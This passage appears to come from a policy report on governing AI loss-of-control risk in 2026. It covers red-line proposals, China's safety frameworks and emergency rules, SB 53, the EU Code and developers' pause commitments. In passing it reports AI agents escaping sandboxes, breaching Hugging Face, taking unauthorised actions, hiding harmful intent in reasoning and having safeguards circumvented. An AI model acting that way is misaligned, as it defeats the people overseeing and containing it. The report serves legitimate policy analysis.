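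His timetable delays regulation at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law. Britain could impose duties on Google DeepMind's London operations without other countries' agreement, but by waiting it makes its own rules depend partly on the United States and China.

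### The case for red lines

Supporters argue that red lines require very little of rival states. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes them as the lowest common denominator, because even hostile governments want to avoid a disaster that would cross their borders. It cites the nuclear and biological weapons treaties that countries negotiated during the Cold War. Zeng, Guan and colleagues make a related academic case for binding both AI systems and the people responsible for them before an existential threat appears.

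A more practical argument comes from July 2026, when OpenAI decided to continue its tests despite repeated warnings. A rule that any unauthorised escape halts the run until an outsider has reviewed it would have taken that decision away from people who wanted the results. The rule would also stop some harmless experiments, but companies can repeat those.

### Wording, verification and rivalry

The objection that the wording is vague is the easiest to answer in principle, because negotiators can add definitions later. The organisers of the Global Call left the details open on purpose, to win broad support. But governments may take credit for agreeing to a principle and never define it. The Seoul promises are a bad precedent, since the companies still use different thresholds more than two years later.

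Verification is a deeper problem. The Global Call's organisers cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Inspecting a model is harder than weighing a chemical stockpile, because the model's behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools and whether it detects signs of a test. AISI found that just rewording GPT-6 Astra's instructions greatly changed how often it attacked outside targets. Inspectors would also need access to internal models, which American and Chinese developers would be very reluctant to show to officials from the other country.

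A shared inspection body would need experts too. AISI's American counterpart has a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV (2026). Registration of large training runs, which the Beijing scientists proposed, would be easier to verify than good behaviour, but it would only help inspectors decide where to look.

Rivalry between the United States and China is another obstacle to agreement. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent argues that keeping a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve given their current relationship. According to VOA, he told a Council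 on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

Rivalry affects some red lines more than others. The United States and China would each give up little by banning AI control of nuclear weapons, since both want their own leaders to decide whether to use them. A ban on AI systems that build their successors without close human approval could slow down whichever country obeys it, and a government would be tempted to cheat and could easily hide it. Burnham worries most about self-improving AI, so the ban he most needs is among the hardest to get both countries to accept.

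Smaller countries could start a treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is binding even though the largest military powers refused to join. But an AI treaty without those two countries would leave out the home countries of most leading developers, so it would have to rely on market access, as the Beijing scientists proposed and as the EU already does with its own rules.

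### Whether any line binds a developer

None of the red lines in these agreements and proposals binds a developer today. The nuclear and military statements concern governments, the Seoul pledge is voluntary, and the Beijing statement and the Global Call are requests. The one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, commits the countries that join it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but sets no limit on self-replication or evading shutdown. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses outright, but these red lines concern what people do with AI.

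The European duty not to proceed with a model that poses unacceptable risk is the closest thing to an enforceable line against loss of control. For companies that signed the Code of Practice, this duty has all three parts of a red line and a regulator to enforce it, but the provider decides what level of risk is unacceptable.

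## China's standards and emergency planning

The Chinese government has published a warning about AI escaping human control every year since 2024, but almost everything it has issued specifically on that danger is advice. Companies' binding duties come mostly from general emergency rules, which officials wrote mainly for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents.

### How the official warnings changed

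China's warnings about loss of control appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), China's main cybersecurity standards body, releases a new version each September under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, describes the first two versions. In the first, from 2024, the committee wrote that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In version 2.0, from September 2025, it added that this could follow a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles. According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, the principle was meant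 to guard against threats to human survival.

This is close to what Apollo Research calls strict loss of control, and a long way from an agent stealing a few credentials.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* came out on September 14, 2026. In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself, as models learn, optimise and improve on their own. It calls for vigilance about whether progress will outrun people's ability to foresee and control it. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 both include an official English text, so foreign readers can check these passages without relying on journalists' translations.

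The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, is vague. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's research centre CISS, found no definition of the term for AI in the Chinese literature. The glossary separates two senses: a system stops working according to its rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to steer and manage it. A factory robot that jams fits the first sense but not really the second, because someone can still unplug it.

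### What the framework asks of developers

Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework contains a method for grading risks and technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary for European standards bodies. Version 3.0 has separate guidelines for those who develop models, those who build them into products, those who run them and those who use them. It also has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents.

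Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that version 2.0 of the framework isn't a binding regulatory document. A developer can currently ignore it without breaking the law. They treat it as a roadmap for later standards. Some of those standards could become mandatory, which is a good reason to take the framework seriously.

Companies also helped write China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Lin (2025) reports in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that the government drafted version 2.0 with research organisations and "leading enterprises". Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of version 3.0, lists a state research academy, a technical centre of the regulator and unnamed companies among the drafters. AI developers only commented on the safety chapter of the European Code of Practice, but they may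 have helped draft the Chinese framework. Outsiders can't tell which passages, if any, they wrote.

The framework also has to fit a policy of spreading AI quickly. In one sentence of version 3.0, TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" and makes preventing risk the starting point and the goal. In 2025 the State Council's opinions on "AI Plus" set adoption targets for agents and new smart devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. One major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

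### AI in the national emergency plan

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new National Overall Emergency Response Plan in February 2025. The plan requires local authorities and government departments to monitor a long list of hazards, which includes earthquakes, animal diseases and financial disturbances and ends with AI safety.

That is the only place where the plan mentions AI as a hazard. It sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security events, without naming AI in any of them. Cybersecurity incidents count as accidents, so officials would presumably treat a break-in by AI agents as an accident, with the internet regulator coordinating the response. A model that disables its monitors inside a laboratory and does nothing else is harder to categorize.

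Several general provisions would still be useful in a breakout:

- An emergency is a sudden event that causes *or may cause* serious social harm, so nobody has to be hurt first.
- The organisation involved must act at once to contain the event and report it truthfully to the local authorities. The plan sets no deadline in hours.
- Once officials have issued a warning, they can suspend business operations where necessary and lawful.
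- For extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous, officials should raise the level of response decisively.
- After the gravest emergencies, the central government investigates the causes and publishes the results under the relevant rules.

On paper, this lets Chinese officials halt operations and open an inquiry without the company's invitation, neither of which California's SB 53 provides for. But the threshold of "serious social harm" is high and undefined. A theft of credentials like the one at Hugging Face might not meet it, and the plan leaves the State Council and its departments to grade incidents. The four breakouts examined earlier all involved American developers, so they don't show how Chinese officials would use these powers.

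President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes doing this with the safety frameworks that developers in other countries already use. The tests and planned precautions in these frameworks closely match the preventive stages of Chinese emergency planning, so a bad test result could serve as the early warning that the national plan lacks for AI.

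On September 22, 2025, TC260 released AI emergency response guidelines, which explain how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines are recommendations and don't explicitly address frontier risks.

### The Cybersecurity Law and the rules on agents

The amended Cybersecurity Law includes a clause on AI. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes it as a policy signal that creates no new binding obligations for developers, and as typical of China's habit of adding AI to existing laws instead of passing a separate one. That may change. In August 2026, a senior Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

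The government has moved faster on agents. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, another version of the Reuters report, says developers must improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from agents' improper behaviour. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and should keep the final say.

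These are sensible demands, and the first covers much of what went wrong at OpenAI. It is less clear how binding they are, because Reuters calls the document both a "policy" and "rules" and mentions no penalty. A duty to "improve" an ability is also easy to meet, since a developer with very poor monitoring could comply by improving it slightly. The word "operational" suggests the glossary's first sense of loss of control, in which a system misbehaves while running, more than a permanent escape.

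TC260 has also published a 90-page report on agents. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats across them. Most are ordinary failures such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the countermeasures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

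The most important document, a mandatory national standard for agent safety, was still being drafted in September 2026. Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive, told Reuters it would be the first in the world. The officials behind it evidently followed the summer's events. On September 1 Wang Lihong of the internet regulator called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real production systems, as happened in the breach of Hugging Face.

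The table sets out what each measure would require if agents at a Chinese developer did the same thing.

| Measure | Legal weight | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| National emergency plan | Government directive | Contain and report the event, if it might cause serious social harm |
| AI clause of the Cybersecurity Law | Law | Nothing new |
| May 2026 policy on agents | Government policy, penalty unclear | Have better means of detecting and blocking the behaviour |
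| Agent safety standard | Mandatory once finished | Nothing yet |
| TC260's frameworks and emergency guidelines | Recommended | Nothing, unless another rule adopts them |

Speeches by Chinese leaders belong in none of these rows because they set no rules that a developer could violate. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and MIRI quotes him as calling for measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI's quotation is in English, with cuts, and was collected to show that China is willing to cooperate. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman called in September for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". Such statements set priorities for officials and may help in the talks with Washington.

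### The Shanghai laboratory's yellow and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has gone further than TC260 in working out when a developer should stop. It published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia in July 2025 and a second version in July 2026. In the framework, a *red line* is an unacceptable outcome and a *yellow line* is an early sign that a model is getting close to one.

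Developers test a model against these lines and place it in one of three zones:

1. In the green zone, they can release it with standard precautions.
2. In the yellow zone, they need stronger safeguards and specific authorisation. They might check customers' identities, filter what goes into and comes out of the model, and control where it runs.
3. In the red zone, they restrict release or even further development.

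The second version has red lines for loss of control, cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and large-scale manipulation.

The idea draws on foreign work. The laboratory had proposed yellow lines in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) as an addition to policies such as Anthropic's. METR's 2023 proposal had therefore reached a Chinese state laboratory within about fifteen months.

The laboratory also tested models against these lines in seven areas, including scheming and self-replication, and reported the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion. A paper of the same title by Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the assessment in February 2026.

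The 2025 results are too old to be reassuring now, and later headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* are gloomier. Concordia, which runs its own monitoring platform, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while "loss-of-control safety" stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

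### Does a state laboratory that builds models count as an outsider?

The Shanghai laboratory trains its own general-purpose models, the Intern series. Any limit it sets for the field also applies to these models, so it has the same reason as OpenAI or Anthropic to set limits they can pass. It isn't independent of the government either. When China Daily covered the new principle on loss of control in TC260's framework, a researcher from the laboratory explained the principle (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*).

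On the other hand, the laboratory is not a company under pressure to sell a model before its rivals do, and its coauthor, Concordia, doesn't train frontier models. It is fairest to count the laboratory's tests of commercial developers' models as outside evaluation, and its tests of Intern models as a developer checking its own work, regardless of who funds the laboratory.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) is a clearer case of outside work. Tong, Zhao and colleagues built this set of tests for frontier risks at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and none of their listed affiliations is an AI company. Like the Shanghai laboratory, they can publish a worrying score but can't make a company act on it.

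### What Chinese companies publish

None of the eight companies on METR's February 2025 list of published safety policies was Chinese. The most detailed document from a Chinese company since then is probably Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia and the developer Z.AI wrote together in November 2026. It covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which Chinese companies have increasingly promoted. (The Chinese model that Hugging Face turned to in July was one of them, Z.AI's GLM-5.2.)

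The framework adopts the Shanghai red lines, including those for loss of control, and calls for suspending the release of a model that crosses one. But it leaves loss of control out of its list of risks. Tse and colleagues explain that there is no substantial evidence that this risk is greater for open models than for closed ones, and promise to add it if such evidence appears.

This argument has some merit, because a model's aims don't change when its developer publishes the weights. But a model needs its weights to copy itself, and an open-weight model can download them. Tse and colleagues also explain at length that a developer can't monitor or recall a model after an open release. The European definition counts losing the ability to shut a model down as loss of control, so this seems like a reason to include that risk.

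The framework returns to the topic near its end, where it warns that a model could form a harmful intention in its reasoning while its answers look compliant. It asks developers to disclose whether anyone monitors the full reasoning or only the final answer.

Z.AI held back GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. It cited dual-use risks, which come from abilities that can serve both harmless and harmful ends, so the delay was mainly a precaution against misuse.

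Other companies have published some relevant work. In October, Concordia AI reported on DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking by agents and on a new safety department at ByteDance, and said that Moonshot had curbed the hacking abilities of its Kimi models. Moonshot also has a reason to look beyond misuse, because its Kimi K3 got out of a sandbox in August during a test by the British institute, according to Reuters.

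Much of this information comes from Concordia, which also wrote frameworks with both the Shanghai laboratory and Z.AI, so it is well informed about Chinese efforts but not independent of them. Its reports suggest that government and developers divide the work differently in China than in the United States. American developers wrote detailed policies on loss of control before any state had a law on it. In China, the government described the danger first, in 2024, and the companies' published work still deals more with misuse and specific faults than with loss of control.

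## How far the public rules rest on the companies' own safety frameworks

Legislators built on the safety frameworks that American developers had already written. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Under both California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, a developer writes a framework and must then follow it. This gives the company's promises legal force but lets the company decide how much to promise.

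### Who chooses the limit

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, according to the text in the AGORA database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). One is the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the statute sets no threshold of its own.

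Suppose a company's framework says it will tighten containment once a model can copy itself to an outside server in nine tests out of ten. If a model reaches nine and the company does nothing, the attorney general can sue, because the act penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". He can also sue if the framework leaves out a required subject. But he can't sue on the grounds that five would have been a more sensible limit, and Cal OES can't order the company to lower it.

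ARI, an American policy group, argues that a company could write in its framework that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. ARI also objects that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found. That is correct, but the framework must describe how the company applies mitigations, and the company must carry out any it promises.

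ARI points out that the bill New York's legislature passed required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. A court could have used that standard to judge whether a developer's framework was too weak. Governor Hochul then had the act amended to resemble SB 53, which has no such standard.

The Code of Practice also leaves each company to set its own limit on acceptable risk, in the form of "systemic risk acceptance criteria". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must set these criteria in advance (CSET, 2025). A company therefore can't quietly accept more risk when a valuable model turns out to be riskier than expected.

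The AI Office can do more than California about a limit that is too lax. It can ask the provider to justify the limit, run its own tests on the model, and argue that the provider has failed to reduce systemic risk as Article 55 requires, even if the provider followed its own criteria. This would be hard to prove, because the Code requires the provider to set its own limit and there is no official one to compare it with.

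### What the frameworks commit to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has two thresholds that matter for loss of control.

The threshold for misalignment covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity to act autonomously and deceptively. It applies once such systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly more likely. Anthropic commits to publishing Risk Reports that describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk. It also recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems won't commit such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee that it will.

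The threshold for automated research applies in either of two cases:

- Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing behind a model by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained progress without significant AI help. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before uses a different baseline, so it does not by itself show that they crossed the threshold. Anthropic decides whether it has reached the threshold.

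The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, rates AI self-improvement as "critical" if AI delivers a new generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. It treats sandbagging, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards as research categories, without the same fixed thresholds. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, has thresholds for models that accelerate AI research. It also addresses models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down, and extends safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

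A threshold set at double speed is reached much earlier than one set at five times the speed. Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires the companies to agree on a common threshold.

Independent assessments in 2025 rated the frameworks poorly. CSET reported that companies had left acceptable risk "almost universally undefined", and cited another review in which fewer than half of firms reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos, who had given feedback on the Code, found that no company's framework fully covered the Code's four main risks; Meta's omitted loss of control.

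These assessments predate SB 53 and the AI Office's powers, so they mainly show what companies wrote when nobody could hold them to it. But the criticism about acceptable risk still applies to Anthropic's current policy, which specifies when a model becomes dangerous enough to need a "strong argument" for safety but not how much danger may remain afterwards. Anthropic admits that one developer's idea of a good assessment may differ greatly from another's.

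### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

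Version 3.0 replaced that commitment on February 24, 2026. Anthropic argued, and repeats in version 3.4, that a careful developer can't make the world safe if it stops while others carry on, because the companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In a close race, when stopping would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

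SB 53 probably didn't apply when Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Shortly before the act took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. This framework covers sabotage and loss of control, and the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The act required Anthropic to explain the change only if the compliance framework repeated the pledge, but Anthropic published an explanation anyway.

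Even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it. SB 53 lets a developer materially change its framework as long as it publishes the new text and "a justification for that modification within 30 days", and no official has to accept the justification. The attorney general could have sued only if Anthropic had broken the pledge while it was still in force.

The Code also allows companies to revise their frameworks. The AI Office sees the full document, but CSET notes that the public gets a summary only under limited conditions. In February the office couldn't yet enforce the rules. A company that changes its voluntary policy still has a duty under the Code not to proceed with an unacceptable risk. A provider might try to define acceptable risk by comparison with its rivals, as Anthropic's policy now allows Anthropic to do when justifying a decision to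 go ahead. The AI Office could reasonably object that a competitor's more dangerous model doesn't make the provider's own model safer.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic writes one document for the law and a different one "for real". Anthropic does have two documents, though it said so openly. SB 53 gives any developer a reason to do the same, because a company that can be fined for breaking the promises in its legal document takes less risk by putting its ambitious promises in a separate one.

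SB 53 does make it harder for a developer to change its framework unnoticed. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including detailed warning signs, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without defining those warning signs. Anthropic's main version history didn't flag the change to this commitment, although a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did. A developer that made a comparable change to its SB 53 framework today would have to publish the change conspicuously and give a reason.

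### Who stopped what in 2026

The table lists the year's main halts at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Announced | What stopped | Who decided | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until the end of June | US government | A way round safeguards against hacking |
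| August 18 | OpenAI's deployment-focused reinforcement learning, for two weeks | OpenAI | The Hugging Face breach |
| August 31 | Anthropic's external hacking tests, and its higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Anthropic | Breaches by its models during tests |
| September 25 | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | Unauthorised behaviour by agents |
| September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Researchers' safety concerns |
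| November 30 | The start of training for Anthropic's next model, and general release of some advanced models | Anthropic | Higher standards for security and alignment |

The only known government order concerned misuse, not loss of control. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and another model. Anthropic blocked access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. When Anthropic tested weaker models, they found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method in over 99 per cent of cases, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days.

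The episode shows how quickly the US government can act. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted some internal use. But no public authority is known to have ordered a halt because of what agents did on their own, even after the breach of Hugging Face.

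OpenAI itself decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic's November delay was voluntary too, and came nine months after the company dropped its pledge to pause. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Smaller research projects continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic's remaining promise probably wouldn't have prevented it from starting training in November as planned, because that promise depends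 on a clear lead.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see training begin. It does find one reason to believe there was a delay. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market filing of October 26, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The best outside assurance about this safety measure therefore came from securities law. The filing also shows that Anthropic had decided on a delay at least five weeks before Amodei's essay made it widely known.

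### Binding promises or self-governance?

Defenders of the technique can point out that before 2026, a California developer that ignored its framework risked only its reputation, whereas now the state can sue. The developer also has to do the work, because only it can retrain a model or rebuild the monitoring around it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues add that rules written too early may entrench ineffective policies. SB 53 instead relies on the companies' expertise. Anthropic's own difficulties support this argument. The company says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and a legislature would probably do no better.

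Critics who accept all of this can still object that AI developers set their own limits as well as doing the engineering. Papadatos compares this with aviation, where manufacturers have to meet a limit set by the regulator. The American regulator requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Papadatos acknowledges that nobody can yet measure most AI risks well enough to set such a figure. That is a reason for regulators to start with cruder limits, such as requiring a halt after any unauthorised escape.

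The two sides also disagree about verification. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an approach that gives government bodies the power to check companies' claims. ARI replies that SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to do this, so it will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is right about California, but the defenders have a better case in Europe, where the AI Office can do its own testing.

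Some developers agree with the critics on this point. Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In June, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had asked Congress for mandatory independent testing and for government authority to block or delay dangerous deployments. Its current policy says third parties should ideally decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate. Neither SB 53 nor the Code provides for such a decision before a release.

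The events of 2026 favour the critics on pauses. Anthropic's most demanding promise was in a voluntary document, and the company withdrew it without needing anyone's permission. There is less evidence on whether legal force makes companies keep their remaining promises. The defenders' best evidence would be a developer that wanted to break its framework and didn't because it feared a lawsuit, but no such case has become public.
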